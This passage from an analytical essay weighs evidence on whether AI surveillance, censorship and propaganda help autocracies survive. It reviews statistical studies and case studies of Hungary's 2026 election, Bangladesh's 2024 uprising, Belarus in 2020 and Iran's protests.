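Frantz and colleagues report that autocracies that rely more on digital repression have a lower risk of protest and use more torture and imprisonment. These autocracies also tend to last longer, but the link is small and statistically insignificant, and Frantz and colleagues do not claim that digital repression causes longer survival.

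Digital repression may affect the survival of autocracies even if its estimated effect is statistically insignificant. If threatened rulers use it most, as the purchases after unrest suggest, it will look less protective than it is. But rich and well-organized autocracies can afford the best systems, and many of them would have survived anyway, which makes the systems look more effective than they are. The correlation alone cannot show which bias is larger.

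Even a strong link between digital repression and regime survival would not directly measure lost transitions to democracy, because more than half of the autocratic regimes that ended after the Second World War were replaced by another autocracy. If digital repression mainly protected rulers from rival autocrats, it would make regimes last longer without preventing many democratic transitions.

As in the work of Chu and colleagues, the contribution of AI is hard to isolate, because an autocrat with good AI usually has other digital controls as well. PRIO describes AI as one layer among many such controls, including biometric databases, internet filters and payment systems, many of which predate recent advances in machine learning.

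The finding on torture counts against the idea that rulers who can identify opponents precisely will need less violence. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems and found a similar pattern. Local governments with the new systems arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. If AI has the same effect, it makes life under autocracy worse, so missing transitions account for a smaller share of its total harm.

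### Censored data and automated propaganda

By contrast, Eddie Yang found that a Chinese censorship model was least accurate in crises, which suggests that AI may fail when a ruler needs it most.

But Yang measured how well software recognized sensitive posts, and a ruler can survive with poor software. In a crisis, the government can stop sorting posts and shut off the internet. Frantz and colleagues note that Iran's government did this during the protests of November 2019. Shutdowns are expensive, so bad data makes control more expensive but doesn't necessarily end it.

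The problem affects text more than faces. People who fear punishment can stop writing what they think, but a camera can still recognize them in a crowd unless they wear a mask. This may be why police AI in China appeared to work in weather that favored unrest, while the censorship model did badly when unrest broke out.

Censorship can also bias AI models trained on censored text. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained language software on two Chinese encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia. The version trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative language, and the difference carried over when they used both versions to rate news headlines. A ruler who relied on such software could badly misjudge public opinion, but the same bias works as propaganda if ordinary people use the software.

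*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3, a 2020 model that is now very outdated, wrote propaganda nearly as persuasive as that of professionals. The study used GPT-3 to write new articles in the style of ones from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns. About 24 percent of Americans who had not read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with about 47 percent of those who read an original and 44 percent of those who read a GPT-3 version.

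*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real website with links to Russia. After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Cheaper propaganda does not necessarily make a regime safer. A government that already controls television and the main websites may gain little from more articles. These experiments also measured opinions about single claims soon after people read about them, whereas a ruler needs people to stay loyal, or at least quiet, for years.

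### Similar systems in democracies

If AI systems themselves kept autocrats in power, one might expect the systems in autocracies to look different from those in democracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, expected large differences and did not find them. They compared six systems at ten stages, from the original idea through purchase and testing to current use:

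| System | Country | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading license plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding wanted people in public places |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Checking welfare applications |
| Lavender | Israel | Marking suspected militants as military targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combining data on people in Xinjiang and flagging some to police |
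| Sfera | Russia | Facial recognition in the Moscow metro |

Several features that can enable repression appeared in both democracies and autocracies. Governments centralized administrative records and gave them to police. Rules failed to deter misuse, officials ignored procedures meant to keep a person in charge, and some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. The use of administrative records fits Chu and colleagues' explanation of why rulers gain more from technology than their opponents do.

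Sania and colleagues also warn that when companies, local police and other agencies each control part of a system, nobody is clearly responsible for the whole. But an executive or army that controls a centralized system can often avoid outside checks.

This qualitative comparison cannot estimate how common these features are. Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control on which they could find enough public information in English. They did not include harmless systems for comparison, so the study cannot show whether those systems have the same features.

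Still, the similarities suggest that a country's institutions matter at least as much as its technology. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, found that it treated some groups unfairly and dropped it. Residents of Xinjiang had no comparable way to stop the Chinese platform. AI is therefore more dangerous in countries that are already autocracies, but an elected leader who weakened the courts could also use existing systems for repression.

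### Why an effect on transitions would be hard to detect

Transitions are so rare that AI could prevent many of them before any statistical test detected the effect. In a hypothetical case, half of today's 92 autocracies use AI for repression, and the two halves are otherwise identical. If 2 percent of the autocracies without AI became democracies each year, that group would have about nine transitions in ten years. The next table gives the chance that an exact test would find a significant difference between the groups at the usual 5 percent level.

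| Effect of AI on the exit rate | Expected transitions without AI | Expected transitions with AI | Chance of detecting the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halved | 9.2 | 4.6 | about 16% |
| Cut by nine tenths | 9.2 | 0.9 | about 70% |
| No exits | 9.2 | 0 | about 90% |

If AI blocked all transitions to democracy, researchers could probably detect it within a decade. If AI only halved the exit rate, they would need more than fifty years of data for a good chance of detecting the effect, and by then people would have lost a great deal of democracy. Real data are less helpful than this example because transitions come in waves and autocracies with advanced AI differ from others in many ways. Regimes collapse more often than they democratize, so a study of survival has a somewhat better chance of detecting an effect. But Frantz and colleagues' statistically insignificant result is roughly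 what one should expect even if the effect is large.

Long periods of calm can also mislead. *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics* (2025) points out that researchers have no general theory of why some autocracies stay stable for decades and then suddenly collapse, as the Soviet Union did. If an autocracy with widespread camera surveillance stays stable for ten years, the surveillance may be helping to keep the regime in power, or a crisis may not have come yet.

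Transitions are rare, so researchers count protests instead, but fewer protests need not mean fewer transitions. Large protest movements often begin as small local ones, so preventing the small ones could prevent a transition many years later. On the other hand, police may mostly be stopping protests over wages or land that would never have threatened the regime. A lack of protests could even make a ruler overconfident, and an overconfident ruler may hold a vote that he loses, as Pinochet did.

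Indices that score countries by their exposure to AI do not solve the problem. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, an early pilot of such an index, tries to measure how vulnerable each country now is to democratic decline that AI makes worse. It starts from five ways AI might worsen this decline, including mass job losses, so its scores cannot show whether AI actually does.

The data are also old. The Chinese contracts end in 2019, the unrest data in 2020 and the export deals in 2021. Facial recognition matched faces, but police still needed people to interpret the results, which is probably why they hired more desk officers. AI agents can now do much of that work, and they can read private messages as well as recognize faces. The effects of 2026 systems may therefore be larger than those measured. They could also be smaller, since opponents now have capable AI too and have had years to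 learn how the cameras work.

Researchers could learn sooner by studying events that are more common than transitions, such as elections, coup attempts and refusals by soldiers to fire on crowds. The 57 electoral autocracies hold perhaps a dozen national elections a year, and rulers sometimes lose them. If AI is closing the routes out of autocracy, rulers with access to it should start to lose fewer elections and face fewer mutinies, probably long before the number of democracies noticeably changes.

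## Recent attempts to remove autocrats who used AI

Since 2019, people in several countries have tried to remove autocratic governments that used AI for surveillance, censorship or propaganda. The cases here include successes and failures, and in each, public evidence shows that the government or its supporters used AI.

This rule leaves out two well-known protest movements. Young protesters brought down Nepal's government in September 2025, but V-Dem counted Nepal as a democracy. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters pulled down "smart lampposts" because they feared facial recognition, but there is little public evidence that police used it against them.

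| Attempt | AI used by the government or its supporters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary, election of 2026 | Fake videos of opponents and of war | The government lost and left office |
| Bangladesh, uprising of 2024 | Fake videos and news reports | The prime minister fled, and a new parliament was elected in 2026 |
| Belarus, protests of 2020 | Facial recognition | The president stayed in power |
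| Iran, protests of 2022 and 2025–26 | Facial recognition and drones | Security forces crushed the protests |

These four attempts took different routes and had different outcomes. Two succeeded, but the cases are not a random sample, so they do not show how often such attempts succeed.

### Hungary's election

V-Dem had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Opposition parties could compete, but Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, controlled much of the media and had rewritten the constitution and the electoral law. In 2024 Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party and became leader of a small rival party, Tisza.

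On 12 April 2026, Tisza won 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report for democracy campaigners. Fidesz won 36.7 percent and 52 seats. Orbán conceded that evening, after 16 years in power.

His government had also tried AI surveillance. In March 2025, parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify anyone who attended one. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not fine the marchers. A government can identify that many people with software more easily than it can punish them, at least if it faces an election within a year.

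### Fidesz's AI-made videos

Fidesz and its allies relied far more on AI for propaganda. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) describes the main videos and concludes that no other EU country had seen so many deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people or events) from government actors. The pro-Fidesz National Resistance Movement published or advertised the six most-watched videos listed in the paper.

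| AI-made video | Published | Plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cartoon attacking Tisza's alleged domestic plans | October 2025 | 28 million |
| A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing a family harmful gifts | December 2025 | 17 million |
| Ukraine's president spying on users of Tisza's app | November 2025 | 10 million |
| Magyar and an adviser taking a young man from his home to be a soldier | October 2025 | 10 million |
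| Magyar as a puppet of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission | November 2025 | 9.2 million |
| Magyar in a straitjacket | October 2025 | 7.4 million |

Hungary has 8.1 million registered voters, so these figures include many repeat views. The advertisements for the Santa Claus video reached at least 1.9 million different people.

Most of these videos were obviously invented, but some could pass for real. Orbán's campaign chief, Balázs Orbán (no relation), posted one in which Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts, using words that other people associated with Tisza had said. Another showed a girl waiting for her father to come home from war, and then his execution. Two anonymous Facebook pages with similar war videos ran 473 advertisements in one constituency, where the justice minister was running. Four of the videos each got two to three plays per eligible voter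 there.

Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025 rather than comply with new EU transparency rules. AI made the ban easier to evade, because a fictional scene without a well-known politician often passed Meta's filters. By the time Meta classified it as political, it had reached hundreds of thousands of people. The opposition used AI much less. Demény and colleagues name only one significant opposition user, the Democratic Coalition, a small party whose allied news site published six fake interviews with Hungarians living abroad.

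### Why the videos did not save Orbán

The videos deceived some people. Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary’s 2026 Election* that 73 percent of 1,000 adults surveyed by telephone in late March had seen AI-made or manipulated political content on social media. Of those, 52 percent had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 percent, or roughly a quarter of all respondents, had at some point believed a fake.

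Krekó and colleagues think public disapproval was a key reason for the failure, since 90 percent of respondents called using such content in politics unacceptable. But people can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it. *Synthetic Influence*, by the same five researchers, warned two days before the vote that vivid fakes can influence even people who know they are fake.

Voters' opinions about the war are better evidence. The videos were meant to convince them that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Political Capital, the Budapest institute that ran the survey, reports in *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* that the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. Among government supporters, 78 percent believed that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62 percent of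 the population rejected the claim. The videos therefore failed to spread the fear much beyond Fidesz voters. They may still have slowed the decline in fear, but nobody knows what people would have believed without them.

The media researcher Ágnes Urbán thinks Fidesz started using AI "too early and in too cheap a way". In *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, an interview by Teczár (2026), she says an image of a German politician leading Magyar on a leash could make even unsophisticated voters suspicious. She also suspects researchers overestimated propaganda's effect on those who believed it and overlooked how it drove everyone else, especially the young, into politics. In the survey, 88 percent of Tisza supporters had seen AI-made content, which fits this idea, but they may simply have spent more time online.

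Several other explanations have little to do with AI:

- The economy had stagnated, prices had risen sharply and public services had deteriorated. Urbán mentions a forecast from economic data alone that turned out to be fairly accurate.
- Voters had a credible alternative. By June 2025, 53 percent thought Magyar would be a competent prime minister, against 44 percent for Orbán.
- Fidesz lost its advantage in paid advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies had paid for 87 percent of political advertising on Meta and Google in Hungary.
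- Magyar warned supporters about smears before they appeared, so they had less effect.
- Tisza organized in person. D-Hub counts more than 2,500 local groups and visits by Magyar to over 700 towns and villages.

One election is not enough to tell how much each of these mattered, and Fidesz's defeat does not prove that the AI campaign had no effect. Tisza led by almost 19 points, so more than 9 percent of all voters would have had to switch from Tisza to Fidesz for the parties to tie. The videos could have gained Fidesz two or three points, which would be a large effect for propaganda, and it would still have lost badly.

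A shift of a few points could decide a closer election. Demény and colleagues cite Slovakia in 2023, where a fake recording of an opposition leader planning to buy votes appeared two days before polling. The last polls had put Robert Fico's party ahead by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and it won by about five. Demény and colleagues see the recording's effect in this gap, but the polls could also have been wrong. *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation Is Not a Political Magic Trick*, an article by fact-checkers in Tech Policy Press, warns against judging the power of disinformation by who won.

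### An election the ruler misjudged

Like Pinochet in 1988, Orbán held a vote he expected to win, and lost. Political Capital argues that Fidesz came to believe its own propaganda, and that friendly pollsters reassured its leaders when they needed a warning. Balázs Orbán later admitted part of this, saying that the party had misread voters' mood and developed its strategy too late (Tüske, 2026, *Orbán Balázs elismerte, mit rontott el a Fidesz a választási kampányban*).

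The Hungarian case weakens the theory that AI will save autocrats by giving them better information. Independent polls had shown since June 2025 that more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Any competent AI adviser could have told Fidesz's leaders this, but so could anyone who read the news. Their unwillingness to believe bad news was a bigger problem than a lack of information.

Orbán might have lost even with better information. With Tisza almost 19 points ahead, he would probably have had to cancel the election, ban the party or falsify the count to stay in power. Any of these would have endangered Hungary's place in the EU, which had already frozen billions of euros in funds for the country. EU rules had also led Meta and Google to stop the advertising that Fidesz relied on. Outside pressure therefore contributed to Hungary's transition, along with Orbán's mistake, and few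 autocracies are as exposed to pressure from a group of democracies.

### What the new majority has done

Magyar took office in May with more than the 133 seats needed to amend the constitution. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) judged in September that the news was good overall. The government had closed an office that Fidesz used to intimidate civil society groups, set up an agency to recover stolen public assets and decided to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

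Other changes have worried people who were glad to see Orbán go. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research center, points out that this effectively bars Orbán from returning as prime minister. The limit also applies to Magyar, which makes it easier to defend than a ban on Orbán alone.

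The next amendment was more controversial. President Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, refused to resign. The constitution already allowed impeachment through the Constitutional Court, but Magyar wanted the head of that court to leave too. The government instead published an amendment to remove both men and gave the public five days to comment. Human Rights Watch, in *Hungary* (2026), accepted that voters had given the government a mandate to repair the damage, but objected to its haste and the lack of due process. One provision made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, the age of the court's head. Human Rights Watch compared this with a 2011 Fidesz law that forced out senior judges by lowering their retirement age, which the EU's highest court found unlawful.

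Parliament passed the amendment in July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent in protest. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) describes a version that allowed the president to be removed for refusing to sign a constitutional amendment and limited members of parliament to 12 years in office. D-Hub reported about a hundred days after the election that the presidency had changed hands.

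Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, writes that Magyar has chosen to "turn Fidesz's super-majoritarian weapons against them". The electoral system favored Tisza about as much as it had favored Fidesz. In 2022 Fidesz won about 68 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, and in 2026 Tisza won 71 percent of the seats with a slightly larger share of the vote. In a fully proportional system, Tisza would have about 110 seats, enough to govern but not to change the constitution alone.

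A good test of Magyar's intentions is therefore whether he gives up this advantage. In July, a senior Tisza member of parliament said the party wanted a more proportional electoral system so that no single party could win a constitutional majority (HNonline.sk, *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá*, 2026). In early December, the government opened a public consultation on how to write a new constitution. The draft law would create a 40-member body including the opposition, civil society groups and universities. In *Így készül az új alkotmány*, Gábor (2026) cites the political scientist Gábor Török, who sees real restraint in the proposal but notes that the body would have no power to decide and the government would write the final text. The government has also promised a referendum, in which voters would make the final decision.

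*Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) cites a finding that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered in the last thirty years declined again within five years. A decline doesn't always end in autocracy, so this doesn't mean Hungary has a 90 percent chance of becoming one again. V-Dem will publish its classification for 2026 in its next yearly report. Even if it classifies Hungary as a democracy, it will be too early to tell how long that democracy will last.

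### Bangladesh: soldiers who would not shoot

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009, and her party won the election of January 2024 after the main opposition party boycotted it. The *Financial Times* reported before the vote that pro-government outlets and influencers were spreading cheap AI-made videos. In one, a fake Tarique Rahman, the exiled opposition leader, suggested keeping quiet about Gaza to avoid annoying the United States.

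The propaganda did little to stop the uprising that began that summer. Students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters. The police and Hasina's supporters attacked them, and the protests grew into a movement to remove her. The government shut down the internet for days. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died, most of them shot by security forces.

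On 4 August, army commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day. Mass protest followed by military defection forced her out, and AI had no visible effect on either. Better surveillance might have found the student organizers early, but by August the government's problem was that too few people were willing to shoot civilians.

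An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus ran the country until an election in February 2026. Rahman's party won a large majority and he became prime minister. As in Hungary, the new democracy began with a dominant winner, but in Bangladesh the winner's main rival, Hasina's party, was not on the ballot because the interim government had banned its activities. Many of her supporters therefore could not vote for the party they preferred.

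### Belarus: police who stayed loyal

The protests in Belarus in August 2020 were enormous for a country of nine million people. Lukashenko's government had access to Kipod, a facial-recognition video platform made by the Belarusian company Synesis. The EU sanctioned Synesis that December for helping the state repress its opponents. It is not publicly known how many protesters the police identified with the software.

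The protesters also had AI. In September 2020 the developer Andrew Maximov published a video of software that appeared to identify masked riot police. It was meant to make officers fear that their neighbors would learn what they had done. Some officers resigned publicly, but nearly all of the security forces stayed loyal.

Russia's support for Lukashenko probably mattered more than either side's software. President Vladimir Putin announced he had prepared a police force to send if the situation got out of control, and promised a loan of $1.5 billion. An officer considering changing sides had to assume that Lukashenko would stay in power. The police arrested tens of thousands of people, and the marches had ended by winter.

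Facial recognition may have been more useful after the protests than during them. The authorities kept arresting people for years for having taken part, often using old photographs and videos as evidence. Protesters could no longer assume they were safe once a protest ended, which makes the next protest harder to start. Lukashenko claimed 87 percent of the vote in January 2025, with no serious opponent. In December 2025 he released 123 prisoners, including the Nobel Peace Prize winner Ales Bialiatski, in return for relief from American sanctions. Foreign pressure had freed some of his opponents, but it had not led to an election they could win.

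### Iran: surveillance and live ammunition

In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. The protests that followed spread across Iran, and protesters called for the end of the Islamic Republic. Security forces killed hundreds of people, and the government survived.

Iran's government then expanded surveillance of women who refused to cover their hair. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that the authorities were using drones, facial recognition at a university entrance in Tehran, and an app that let approved users report a woman's car to the police. Many women in the large cities continued to go out without a headscarf.

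The surveillance did not prevent the next uprising either. In late December 2025, merchants in Tehran closed their shops after the currency collapsed, and their protest soon grew into a nationwide one against the regime. Early detection is least able to stop protests like this, in which a shared economic shock brings people out without much planning. In January the government cut off the internet and security forces fired on the crowds. Officials acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more.

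Two other possible routes out of autocracy then opened almost at once. American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, on 28 February 2026. In March, within days of his death and in the middle of a war, the regime's own council of clerics chose his son Mojtaba, a member of the same inner circle, to succeed him.

### How much the cases can prove

The fall of Orbán and Hasina shows that present AI does not make every autocracy safe. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI makes transitions rarer. Suppose that 40 autocracies used AI against their opponents for seven years, and that without AI each would have had a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy each year. The next table shows how likely one or two transitions would be if transitions were independent.

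| Effect of AI on the exit rate | Expected transitions | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.6 | over 99% | 98% |
| Halved | 2.8 | 94% | 77% |
| Cut by nine tenths | 0.56 | 43% | 11% |
| No exits | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A single transition to democracy would be unsurprising even if AI had prevented nine out of ten. If Hungary and Bangladesh both count as democracies, there have been at least two. Two transitions would make such a strong effect less likely, but would be expected if AI had halved the rate of transitions. A full count might find more, which would be further evidence against the strongest effects.

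The Hungarian result also applies only to some autocracies. Orbán allowed a real opponent to campaign, did not control Facebook or YouTube, and faced independent news sites with large audiences. In China, the police would stop an opposition leader from touring 700 towns, and censors would remove a livestream answering a deepfake. Bangladesh is a little more relevant to closed autocracies, since an uprising does not require an election. But Hasina's opponents had legal parties and years of organizing experience, and her army, unlike China's, was not an arm of the ruling party.

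A list of attempts leaves out the cases in which surveillance worked best, because in those cases no attempt began. All four governments here had already failed to prevent a mass movement, so they are better evidence of what AI can do against such a movement than of how often it keeps one from forming.

Hindsight also affects the explanations. In *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election* (January 2026), Szelényi warned that Fidesz would use unprecedented manipulation to stay in power. If Orbán had won narrowly, people would now cite the same videos, survey and 37 percent of viewers who had believed a fake as evidence that AI propaganda works.

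Finally, these governments used fairly limited AI. Fidesz used it to make short videos, while Belarus and Iran used it for facial recognition. There is no public evidence that any of the four had AI agents reading private messages nationwide, and none had an automated army. These cases therefore cannot show how either would change the outcome.
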